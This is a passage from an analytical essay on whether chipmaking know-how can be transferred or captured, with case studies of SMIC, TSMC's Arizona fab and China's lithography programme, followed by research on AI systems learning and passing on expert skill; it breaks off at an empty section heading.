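Liang Mong Song's move to SMIC, after years at TSMC and Samsung, comes closest to a transfer of people alone. When he became joint chief executive in October 2017, SMIC had been trying to develop a 14 nm process for about two years. According to press reports, the yield of that process rose from 3% to 95% within 300 days of his arrival. SMIC began selling 14 nm chips in late 2019.

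If both figures refer to the same chip, the yield formula implies that the number of defects fell by a factor of almost 70. Cleaning up random contamination rarely reduces defects so quickly, so the engineers more likely found a few process faults that had ruined nearly every chip. Experience with similar faults helps most with this kind of problem.

SMIC has never published the data behind the two percentages, and the first may come from an early test chip and the second from a simpler one. SMIC also already had the machines, a partly developed process and a large engineering staff before Liang came. Other companies had been selling 14 nm chips for years, so the newcomers were repeating something they already knew how to do. Even so, within a year or two a few people seem to have supplied much of what a well-equipped company lacked.

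This is also the example that AI could most plausibly imitate, if the team's main contribution was to recognise faults. But TSMC and Samsung own the records of how they solved these problems at 14 nm, and a model can't learn from those records without access to them.

### TSMC's factory in the desert

TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona, shows how long a transfer takes when the owner is willing and has plenty of money. The company announced the project in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025 and blamed a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment. The first fab still began volume production in late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

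TSMC moved people as well as documents and machines. It brought American recruits to Taiwan for training that lasted a year or more, and it sent experienced staff to the United States. The *New York Times* reported in August 2024 that about half of the 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. TSMC expects over 18,000 people to work there eventually, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). Cheng's *Rebuilding the American edge* (2026) points to the difficulty of restoring technical expertise that the United States lost long ago.

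TSMC's results in Arizona have been good. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American business, had said the early yield there was about four percentage points above that of comparable plants in Taiwan. This was the company's own figure from trial production, and TSMC doesn't publish yields for individual fabs. Its customers' purchases are better evidence. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) reports that the plant is supplying that number to Apple. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, adds that the first fab now contributes to TSMC's profits.

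Early fears that Taiwanese methods would fail with American workers have therefore proved wrong, at least for this process. But the first Arizona fab makes 4 nm chips, using a process that TSMC had already run in Taiwan for years. The second fab will make 3 nm chips, which TSMC has produced in Taiwan since 2022. Workers finished the building in 2025, and TSMC has now moved the start of volume production up to the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026), an account of its October earnings call. On that schedule, equipping the building and getting the process working will take about two years, and volume production will start almost five years later than it did in Taiwan.

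Much of this delay is a business decision, not a limit on how fast know-how can move. TSMC develops each new process in Taiwan and had no reason to rush an older one abroad. Researchers also know fairly little about what determines the speed. Salomon and Martin (2008), in *Learning, knowledge transfer, and technology implementation performance*, studied how long chipmakers around the world took to build new facilities. They noted that getting a facility fully operational can be difficult and slow, and that earlier research had explained little about why some companies do it better than others.

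TSMC seems to consider it essential to run fabs itself. It has been discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build. Zhang reports that C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said that various forms of cooperation were possible but that TSMC would have to run the plant. Wei may have set this condition as much to protect secrets as because he thinks nobody else could do the job.

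### What moved and what followed

| Transfer | What moved | What the recipient already had | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel to its own new factories | Documents, identical machines and staff | Full support from the owner | Yields close to the original plant's almost from the start |
| RCA to Taiwan, from 1976 | A licence, a process and training for a few dozen engineers | Trained scientists and a plant that assembled chips | A good yield within months, but decades to reach the frontier |
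| American chips to the Soviet Union | Sample chips and some equipment | A large electronics industry with weaker tools | Working copies and a lasting lag |
| Western secrets to East Germany | Documents, samples and some equipment | Strong engineering, but a small market and few of the best machines | Higher productivity across industry, but few advanced chips |
| Liang and colleagues to SMIC, 2017 | A team | Machines, staff and a process that barely worked | A reported rise in yield from 3% to 95% within a year |
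| TSMC to Arizona | Documents, machines and about 1,100 staff from Taiwan | Very little local experience with TSMC's methods | Yields at least as good as in Taiwan, over four years after the announcement |

People moved in all four of the transfers that worked well, while the two disappointing ones, to the Soviet Union and East Germany, relied mostly on documents and samples. But the four successful recipients also had access to the right machines, which the other two mostly lacked. These six cases therefore can't show whether people or machines made the difference, especially since the two disappointing transfers were also to planned economies.

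SMIC's experience with Liang is limited evidence that machines were not enough, since the machines were already in place before his team arrived and the yield was very poor until then. No case shows what a company could do with good machines and a leading company's complete records but none of its people, because the only well-equipped factories that have had such records so far belong to the companies that wrote them. AI would make that combination more useful.

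## China's attempt to build its own lithography machines

China is trying to build immersion DUV and EUV machines without ASML's cooperation, and its programme is the most direct test so far of how well know-how protects a chokepoint. The government can spend heavily and assign thousands of engineers to the work. The programme has some former ASML staff and parts from older ASML machines. It lacks a licence, help from ASML's suppliers and, as far as anyone has shown, a complete EUV machine to study.

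### Light, test chips and production

News reports often treat any progress in lithography as a breakthrough, but they blur three milestones that can lie many years apart:

1. A machine makes light of the right wavelength and carries it through its optics.
2. A machine prints test chips that work. Engineers can spend days on one wafer, retune the machine in between and throw most of the chips away.
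3. A fleet of machines runs profitably in a fab, day and night, with good yields.

ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came only in 2019. During those years, its engineers improved almost everything about the machine. ASML's *EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award* reports that the later systems are 2,500 times as fast as the first prototype. If a modern machine prints 150 wafers an hour, the prototype would have needed almost 17 hours to print one.

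A machine can also print very fine patterns and still be useless for mass production. In 2025 the Hangzhou city government announced Xizhi, a Chinese machine that draws circuits with a beam of electrons and can reportedly make lines 8 nm wide. Chinese media presented it as a way round ASML, but it is far too slow to make AI chips in large numbers because, as CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains, the beam has to draw the pattern point by point.

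### The prototype in Shenzhen

A secret government project finished building a prototype EUV lithography machine in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The machine, which fills almost an entire factory floor, generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip when the investigation appeared in December 2025. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware still described it as a prototype that had produced no chips. Much of Reuters' account depends on two unnamed sources. The Chinese authorities did not comment, and neither did Huawei, which coordinates the companies and institutes involved.

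A team of former ASML engineers built the prototype, and the two people said that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without the engineers' knowledge. If so, know-how moved with people, as it did with Liang Mong Song's team at SMIC, despite the confidentiality agreements that all ASML staff had signed. But the team also had parts from older ASML machines, and nobody outside the project can tell how far the engineers would have got without those parts.

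The project has made more progress on light sources than on mirrors. A former head of light source technology at ASML now has a team at a Shanghai research institute, which filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The prototype lags mainly because the researchers have struggled to obtain optics like those that Zeiss makes for ASML. This difference is only weak evidence that the project depends on hiring insiders for their know-how, because even Zeiss's own engineers could not make such mirrors without very specialised equipment for polishing and measuring them.

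Small faults in the mirrors matter because the losses multiply from one mirror to the next. Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so if the light bounces off 11 mirrors on its way to the wafer, about 2% of it arrives (0.7^11). If each mirror reflected 60% instead, about 0.4% would arrive, less than a fifth as much. Errors in the mirrors' shape would also blur the pattern.

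The team first tried and failed to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus, then made the prototype many times larger to get more power. Tupolev made a similar compromise when he accepted aluminium sheet of the wrong thickness for his copy of the B-29. A huge machine is good enough for making light, and perhaps for printing test chips, but it would be awkward in a fab, where floor space is expensive and engineers have to keep every part stable.

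The project is also recording know-how. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from DUV and EUV machines while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed get a bonus. The footage captures some of what a written manual would leave out. It could also one day help train an AI system, though Reuters doesn't mention any such plan.

Secrecy probably slows the work. Huawei keeps its teams isolated, so they don't know what the others are doing. This makes leaks less likely, but systems integration depends on engineers finding out how their part disturbs the others.

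### Fifteen watts

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. The company claims that 90% of it is Chinese-made, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). The company still has to solve major problems with power and long-term stability, and it expects mass production to be several years away.

ASML's strongest industrial EUV source delivers 600 W, according to *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026). ASML long considered 250 W the minimum for high-volume production, according to IEEE Spectrum. With the same optics and photoresist, a 15 W source would take 40 times as long as a 600 W source to expose a wafer. The number of wafers per hour would fall by a smaller factor, because the machine also spends time loading and positioning them.

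The early history of EUV suggests how long the remaining steps might take. Chipmakers had planned to introduce EUV around 2010 but had to wait almost another decade, and weak light sources were by far the main reason, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power*. In early 2013 the sources in trial machines still produced roughly 10 W, but progress then became much faster. *EUV bet settled as source powers climb* (2015) reports that by February 2015 a prototype from ASML's Japanese competitor Gigaphoton delivered 140 W, although it was switched on only half the time. ASML reached 200 W about a year later.

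The pioneers of EUV lithography took roughly six years to go from a light source of about 10 W to commercial chips. A Chinese company might need less time because it knows which approach worked, or more because ASML already had Zeiss's mirrors in 2013 and a nearly complete machine that needed a better light source.

Outside experts were unimpressed by the announcement. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China may be publicising prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Ahn said that a South Korean company could also claim to have built an EUV light source and printed a pattern with it, but that this would mean little for commercial production. Another South Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, said that state-backed projects need results to show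 their funders.

These are good reasons to doubt what Chinese companies announce, but the Shenzhen project announces nothing, and its light source may be much stronger than 15 W. The start-up's prototype is therefore a poor guide to the best that China can do.

ASML has tested a 1,000 W light source, but a spokesperson told heise online's *EUV Lithography* that this was a research milestone, not a commercial one. Before customers can use the source, ASML has to adapt the rest of the machine, which must withstand the extra power for years and move the photomasks faster. If ASML succeeds, a Chinese source that eventually reaches 250 W will be far behind it.

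### Five immersion machines

China is further along with immersion DUV. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin, July 2026) identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) in registered capital. The company has taken over teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long China's main lithography company, and from a Huawei-linked start-up. It plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

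Potkin's source, a person familiar with the matter, called this mass production but said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. SMIC and two other large Chinese chipmakers were due to receive machines in 2026. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five and that fabs were testing them at 28 nm.

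These machines have long been able to produce their light, which is much easier at 193 nm than at 13.5 nm. The fabs now have to find out whether the machines can print good chips all day. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase, quoted by Potkin, wrote that high-volume manufacturing depends on "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". Overlay is how precisely the machine lines up each layer with the one below. It matters even more in multi-patterning, where several exposures have to fit together within a single layer, so a machine that passes its tests at 28 nm could still be useless at 7 nm.

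If Aishengna does build 20 machines in 2027, it will produce more immersion machines than Nikon has sold in any recent year. But Nikon has decades of experience and still finds few buyers, so building a machine is not enough to persuade chipmakers to buy it.

China's record gives another reason for caution. Ahn told Jo that China had caused excitement a few years earlier with a machine that used the same wavelength of light, but that he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production. James (2026) notes in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* that a fab with Chinese machines would still depend on foreign photoresist, since Chinese suppliers have almost none of that market.

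The newest claim comes from SMEE, which still sells machines under its own name. It says that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking machines are now Chinese and that the machines are moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The percentage is hard to interpret because the last 10% may well contain the parts that are hardest to make. SMEE has also mostly sold older types of machine, and CSIS put its world market share at only 4% even among the oldest of these.

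### SMIC's most advanced chips

SMIC's progress in making chips is distinct from China's progress in building lithography machines. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights examined a new Huawei phone processor and concluded that it was made with SMIC's most advanced process so far. The process packed transistors more densely than SMIC's 7 nm process but was still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

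SMIC made its advanced chips with ASML's immersion machines, so the chips are evidence that Chinese engineers have become very good at using foreign equipment, not that China can build its own. That skill may still help China build machines, because engineers who have pushed ASML's equipment this far should be able to give Aishengna the accurate fault reports a toolmaker needs.

### Did an EUV machine reach China?

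In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied it. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri) quotes the company's statement that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine".

US officials told Bloomberg they had indications that ASML had exported equipment related to EUV, but they would not show evidence because it was sensitive. No evidence has become public, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so one would be difficult to move secretly and even harder to run. *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, from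 Tom's Hardware, describes an internal ASML presentation listing 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired ones, none of them in China. The machines communicate with ASML continuously, so the company would notice if one lost contact. SMIC once bought an EUV machine, but it never left the Netherlands.

ASML's denial is compatible with the Reuters investigation. ASML was speaking about its own shipments, while Reuters's sources said the project had found parts of older machines on second-hand markets. US officials may have picked up signs of the Shenzhen prototype, which contains some of these parts, and mistaken it for a complete ASML machine. The accusation is unproven on the public evidence.

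### Why taking a machine apart may not be enough

Gilli and colleagues (2026) wrote their article on reverse engineering in response to this accusation. They accept that a smuggled machine would help Chinese engineers understand individual components and some of the design, but they doubt that it would enable China to build large numbers of competitive machines.

Their main reason is systems integration. Inside an EUV machine, a laser vaporises tin droplets while the photomask accelerates as quickly as a car going from 0 to 100 km/h in a fraction of a second. The heat and vibration would ruin the pattern if they reached the mirrors or the wafer. The machine has to stay within its tolerances for months, and even passing traffic can push it outside them. Someone who takes the machine apart can measure a bracket but can't learn which vibration its designers were trying to suppress, or how many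 earlier brackets failed.

The people with this tacit knowledge work for many organisations. An EUV machine has about 700,000 parts, including those inside its subsystems. ASML develops many of them with its roughly 5,000 suppliers and keeps changing the specifications until everything works together. No engineer understands the whole machine, so recruits can bring only part of the know-how, as Britain found when its scientists returned from Los Alamos.

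A working machine would also need compatible materials and supporting equipment. Photoresist can release molecules that contaminate the mirrors, so chemists have to develop it for a particular machine and test it with the equipment that coats, develops and etches the wafer. Tokyo Electron sells nearly all the machines that coat wafers with EUV photoresist and develop it. Two or three companies, including Hoya and AGC of Japan, make the blank plates for EUV photomasks, and the Japanese company Lasertec has a near-monopoly on the tools that inspect the finished masks with EUV light. Gilli and colleagues argue that if China replaced all of these materials and tools, it would have to solve the integration problem a second time, across the whole supply chain.

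Finally, the machines need people to keep them running. ASML has roughly 10,000 support engineers in its customers' fabs, and each trains for close to a year before working on a machine alone. One engineer noticed that a cooling hose felt very slightly distorted. If it had burst, the machine would have stopped.

The argument about integration is convincing and fits the history of stealth fighters and jet engines, but the one about maintenance is weaker. The 10,000 engineers presumably look after thousands of DUV machines as well as the 314 EUV machines, and China would start with only a handful of machines. A sensor could probably detect a distorted hose, just as it could detect a failing pump.

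China also lacks knowledge that is secret rather than tacit, such as ASML's specifications and the recipes for photoresists. The article does not separate the two kinds, so it cannot show how much protection would remain after a very large theft.

Gilli and colleagues also point out that China has still not caught up with ASML's immersion machines of the late 2000s. This is some of the best evidence for their view, because the technology is old and well understood. But part of the delay has another explanation. Until recently, Chinese fabs could buy as many immersion machines from ASML as they wanted, so they had no reason to put up with worse Chinese ones, and Chinese toolmakers had few chances to learn from customers.

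### What could make China faster than ASML

China will probably need less time than the 18 years ASML took to get from a prototype to commercial chips. ASML did not know whether EUV would ever work in a fab, and its customers doubted it for years. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that the Chinese "aren't starting from zero" because commercial EUV now exists. He considered success a matter of time, provided the light source becomes powerful, reliable and clean enough. The Soviet bomb project had a similar advantage but was still slower than the American one.

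China also has plenty of money. CSIS cites an announced investment of $43 billion in domestic EUV lithography, while ASML says it spent billions of euros before the first commercial chips. But state funding can slow a programme down. According to CSIS, such funding in China often leads to duplicated work and sustains failing projects because they have political support. Companies and local governments then exaggerate their results to keep the funds coming. Aishengna may be an attempt to avoid this, since it combines competing teams in one company.

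Chinese companies have already caught up a good deal in other kinds of chipmaking equipment. According to Tom's Hardware, they now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, but this is weak evidence of progress because KLA specialises in inspection. Stronger evidence is that TSMC has reportedly used etching machines from the Shanghai company AMEC in its advanced fabs. Etching, like lithography, requires know-how that engineers build up through years of trials with customers, so AMEC's success is evidence that Chinese firms can acquire it. However, the parts of an EUV machine are much harder to make work together, and they include mirrors like those from Zeiss, which no etching machine needs.

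China could also try to avoid ASML's hardest steps. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing are working on a light source that uses a beam of electrons in a particle accelerator instead of tin droplets, and are moving from laboratory demonstrations towards a dedicated facility. Gilli and colleagues call this kind of leap China's most rational bet, because ASML's long experience with tin would no longer be an advantage. But even with a new light source, China would still need the mirrors, the photoresist and years of integration work.

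Demand from Chinese fabs may matter more than any of this. Aishengna's machines will improve fastest if fabs run them hard and report every fault, but a fab that does so loses wafers it could have printed on an ASML machine. Chinese buyers still accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, so they evidently prefer foreign machines while they can get them. If the United States and its allies stopped both the sale and servicing of immersion machines in China, Chinese chip production would suffer at first. But fabs would then have to use domestic machines, which would give the toolmakers the practice they have lacked.

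## Experiments on AI capturing and passing on expert skill

Chinese toolmakers lack practice, and AI might teach them some of what they would learn from it. Researchers have recently tested whether AI systems can learn experienced workers' skills and pass them on to beginners. They studied tutors, call-centre staff, IT apprentices and novices in a biology laboratory. None of these studies took place in a fab, so their value for chipmaking depends on how closely the work studied resembles a chip engineer's.

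### Eight steps from 320 conversations

The usual way to capture an expert's knowledge is to interview the expert. Cho and colleagues instead gave a language model records of maths tutoring and asked it to work out how the expert tutors thought. Each record contained a primary-school pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o read 320 of these records and listed eight steps for dealing with a pupil's mistake.

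The experts' own account came from an earlier project, in which researchers interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework. Under the framework, a tutor infers the type of error, chooses a strategy, and is clear about what the strategy is for.

Cho and colleagues then recruited adults online who had never tutored maths and gave most of them one of four kinds of guidance. Each participant wrote replies to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared the average with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

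| Guidance for the novices | Number of novices | How far they scored below experts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| The experts' own three-step framework | 87 | 0.43 |
| The model's steps, written without any conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| The model's steps from the conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| The model's steps from the conversations, with no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

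Novices with the unrestricted steps scored about as well as the experts. Their gap with the experts was 0.52 points smaller than that of novices with the experts' framework, a statistically significant but modest difference on a ten-point scale.

Novices with the model's list outscored those with the experts' framework mainly on caring, by 0.82 points, and the two groups did not differ significantly in usefulness. The list's advice was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies from novices who had it opened with something like "Good try". The experts' framework mentioned encouragement only as one of about ten possible strategies, so the model's list apparently captured a habit that the experts did not think to stress.

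The format of the advice also mattered. When the researchers limited the model to three steps, its advice was no better than the experts'. A concrete checklist may be easier for a beginner to follow than a framework with a menu of options, but format alone doesn't explain the result. The steps the model wrote without any conversations were also a long checklist, and they did no better than the framework. The model's advice was better than the experts' only when it had the example conversations and could choose its own format.

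It is less clear that the knowledge was tacit. In a companion test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, and general teaching tips from two American college websites helped it about as much overall as the eight steps did. The steps made the replies more useful, but the tips made them at least as caring. So the encouragement that accounted for the novices' improvement was already available in writing, and the experts had merely left it unstated.

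A model also scored the replies. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). A fab would have less trouble evaluating advice, because it could test whether the resulting chips work, which is a better measure than ratings from a model or a tutor.

The result depends on how capable the model is. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, extracted steps that did not improve its own replies, while two Claude models from late 2025 produced results similar to GPT-4o's. GPT-4o is well behind the models of late 2026, so the method can probably do more now than the experiment showed.

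An equivalent record for a fab would show a faulty wafer, a junior engineer's first guess about the cause and a veteran's correct diagnosis. Fabs keep the measurements and usually the final diagnosis. They have less reason to keep the wrong guesses, although a model could learn a lot from comparing them with the correct diagnoses.

### Two months of experience that look like six

In a larger study, *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) used data from 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant. The developers had trained the assistant on the company's past conversations and taught it to favour the kinds of reply that the company's best agents gave. During chats with customers, the assistant suggested replies, which the agent could use, change or ignore. Some agents got the assistant months before others, so the economists could compare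 agents who had it with those who did not yet.

The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain for novices and low-skilled agents at 34% and suggested that the assistant was spreading the practices of more skilled workers. Agents with two months of experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months who worked without it.

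The agents seem to have kept some of the skill. When the assistant broke down, those who had been using it still worked faster than before they got it.

These results count against the prediction, drawn from the theory of absorptive capacity, that the strongest recipients gain most. But all the agents helped customers of the same company and could draw on the same colleagues' conversations. They resembled new recruits at TSMC rather than engineers at SMIC. A rival company would have needed the conversations, or the trained assistant itself, to get the same benefit.

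The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems. Agents already knew how to handle common ones, and the assistant had too few examples of very rare ones. A mature process at a large fab produces many moderately rare faults, but a new process produces faults that nobody has seen before, and these matter most at the frontier.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, had similar results. AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but did not measurably reduce the number of customers who had to try again. It may also have disrupted the working habits of the best agents. If so, relying on such a tool could raise a company's average performance while weakening the agents the tool learns from.

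AI can also help beginners do work they haven't been trained for. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools access to AI. On tasks beyond their formal training, access raised performance by 26–31 percentage points. Gains tended to be largest on the tasks apprentices did worst without help. But apprentices who knew more about AI generally gained more, so some prior skill still matters, even if it is skill with AI rather than with the task.

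### Asking around a simulated company

Know-how in a large organisation is often scattered among many people. No one person understands the whole of an EUV machine, for instance. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI agent could gather such knowledge by asking one person after another.

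The experiment was entirely simulated, with a small language model playing the employees. Each imaginary company had 20, 75 or 200 staff and a table of data that only one employee fully understood. Facts about the table's columns had spread from that person to some colleagues, much as an infection spreads. The agent started with a random junior employee, asked questions, rewrote its description of the table, graded the result and decided whom to ask next. If somebody mentioned a colleague who might know more, the agent went to that colleague.

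In 820 of 864 runs (94.9%), the agent's final description mentioned every column. This is a weak test of the descriptions' content, because the agent had the column names from the start. An AI judge assessed the content more directly and gave the descriptions 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.7 for coherence.

The agent rarely needed the person who knew everything. In companies of 200, it reached that person in only 14% of runs, and across all the simulations, whether it did had almost no relation to how faithful its descriptions were. If real organisations worked like this, a company could rebuild a departed expert's knowledge from what colleagues remembered, and so could an outsider who managed to question enough of them.

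The simulation was easier for the agent than a real organisation would be. The simulated employees held their facts as written text and had no reason to hide them, so the knowledge was tacit only in Collins's broadest sense. A real engineer may not know which of her habits matter, may explain them wrongly, or may hide what she knows because she fears for her job. Zuin and colleagues have started to use the agent with real employees at their company, Kunumi, and report better documentation as a preliminary result.

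### Eight weeks at the bench

All of this work took place on a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI also helps with physical work, involving 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on a series of tasks in a well-equipped biology laboratory. They were trained in safety and in using language models but not in laboratory techniques, and could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading language models of the time, and the other 76 access to the internet only.

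Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that this result surprised many experts. In a companion survey, forecasters had expected about 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to succeed.

So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When they pooled the results of all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but does little to rule out a moderate one.

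The AI group did make more progress along the way, with a larger share getting through 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In one task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance.

The researchers had expected that task to be hard, because people normally learn it from a mentor and it seems to depend on tacit knowledge. But more than half of the novices who had only the internet taught themselves to do it. Experts may overestimate how much of a skill beginners must learn in person, perhaps because they learned it that way themselves. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a video shows what the hands should do. The engineers filming desks in Shenzhen seem to assume this too.

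### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and found an explanation other than tacit knowledge for part of the failure. Some people took the trial as proof that tacit knowledge protects laboratory work from AI.

One of the tasks began with decisions about materials and method that a novice could make at a desk. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. That low rate may overstate how much poor manual skill held them back, because many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials, and only 29 used a combination in their last attempt that could have worked. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the bench was about 41%.

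The models had often given bad advice about these decisions. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the most serious mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. A new trial might therefore find a larger benefit. Physical skill would still matter, since most people with a workable plan failed anyway. Some of them, though, might have succeeded with better advice during the work.

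The UK's AI Security Institute has published more worrying results. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for one kind of experiment with AI as with only the internet. The institute also said that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. A feasible plan is far from a finished experiment, but the 2025 trial shows that bad plans were a large part of the problem.

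Trials like these go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues were running theirs. METR estimates that their trial cost $1.9 million and suggests that researchers run such trials about twice a year.

A trial with novices probably understates how much AI could help with chips. Novices often can't tell when a model is wrong or think of the right follow-up question, and Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason why AI helped so little. Chinese lithography engineers would notice much of the bad advice and know what to ask next, so a model that could supply information they lacked would help them more. It is less clear whether any model could supply it, because ASML does not publish its methods as biologists do.

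### How the next experts learn

A company that captures its experts' judgement in software may need fewer beginners, who would otherwise become its future experts. Several economists have warned about this. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), Enrique Ide models an economy in which young workers pick up tacit knowledge by working beside older ones. An employer that automates entry-level work saves money immediately, but much of the harm falls on other employers, who later find fewer skilled people to hire. Companies therefore automate more of this work than is good for the economy as a whole. Ide roughly estimates that this could reduce long-run annual growth in US output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points.

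Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo make a related argument in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025). Junior staff in effect exchange routine work for training. If AI does that work for almost nothing, they have less to offer and employers have less reason to train them. Training continues if AI also makes fully trained experts much more valuable, because juniors then have more to gain from becoming experts.

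Both are theoretical models, but something like this has happened in surgery. The sociologist Matt Beane found that surgical robots let a senior surgeon do most of an operation without help. Trainees who would once have helped operate spent much of the time watching, and many qualified with little practice.

Experiments with students show that AI can also weaken learning when nobody loses a job. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 undergraduates at a large American university. Sections with access to an AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than other sections of the same course, and their students participated much less in the course's online activities. The students seem to have used the tutor instead of doing work that would have taught them more.

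How people use AI can affect how much they learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises a trial in which 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. Those who used AI with a structured method for asking questions scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a later test without AI than those who had only lecture slides. Those who used AI as they liked scored about the same as the slides group. In another trial the paper covers, neither free nor guided use of AI changed exam results, and students with AI attempted fewer practice questions. The German apprentices understood their tasks no worse immediately afterwards, but the published result doesn't cover what they could do alone a year later.

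In chipmaking, the danger is greatest for the companies that now hold the know-how. Suppose TSMC used AI for most of the fault-finding that its young engineers do. Yields might rise for several years while veterans were still there to catch the system's mistakes. Once they retired, the company would depend on software it could no longer check properly. American nuclear weapons designers moved towards this kind of dependence during the testing pause of 1958–61, when they began to believe the results of their simulation programs.

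A Chinese company trying to catch up faces the same danger. If it used AI to solve its present problems, it might train fewer of the engineers who could solve the next ones. But it has less to lose, because it has fewer experts to replace.

### Games rebuilt from the finished program

AI has done much better at a task that needs no expert to teach it. Video games are sold as machine code, which computers can run but people can barely read. Hobbyists have long tried to reconstruct the original source code, and a volunteer team could spend years on one game. By autumn 2026, they were using AI agents to do this far faster. The hobbyist site decomp.dev announced in October that it would close because AI had broken the community side of the work, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026).

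As TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains, decompiling a game suits AI because a computer can check each result against the original. An agent writes a piece of source code and runs it through a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. It then compares the output with the corresponding machine code in the game. If they differ, the comparison shows where, and the agent can keep revising the code all night without a person checking its progress.

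The agent gets a working copy without recovering what the original programmers knew, such as why they chose one method over another or which versions they threw away. For many purposes a working copy is enough, just as the robot can ride a bicycle without having a cyclist's knowledge.

The game experiment is a more serious challenge to tacit knowledge than the tutoring experiment because its agents needed only the finished product and a fast, reliable test. The tutors' model needed hundreds of examples of experts at work, which a company can keep secret.

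### What a fab can and cannot offer

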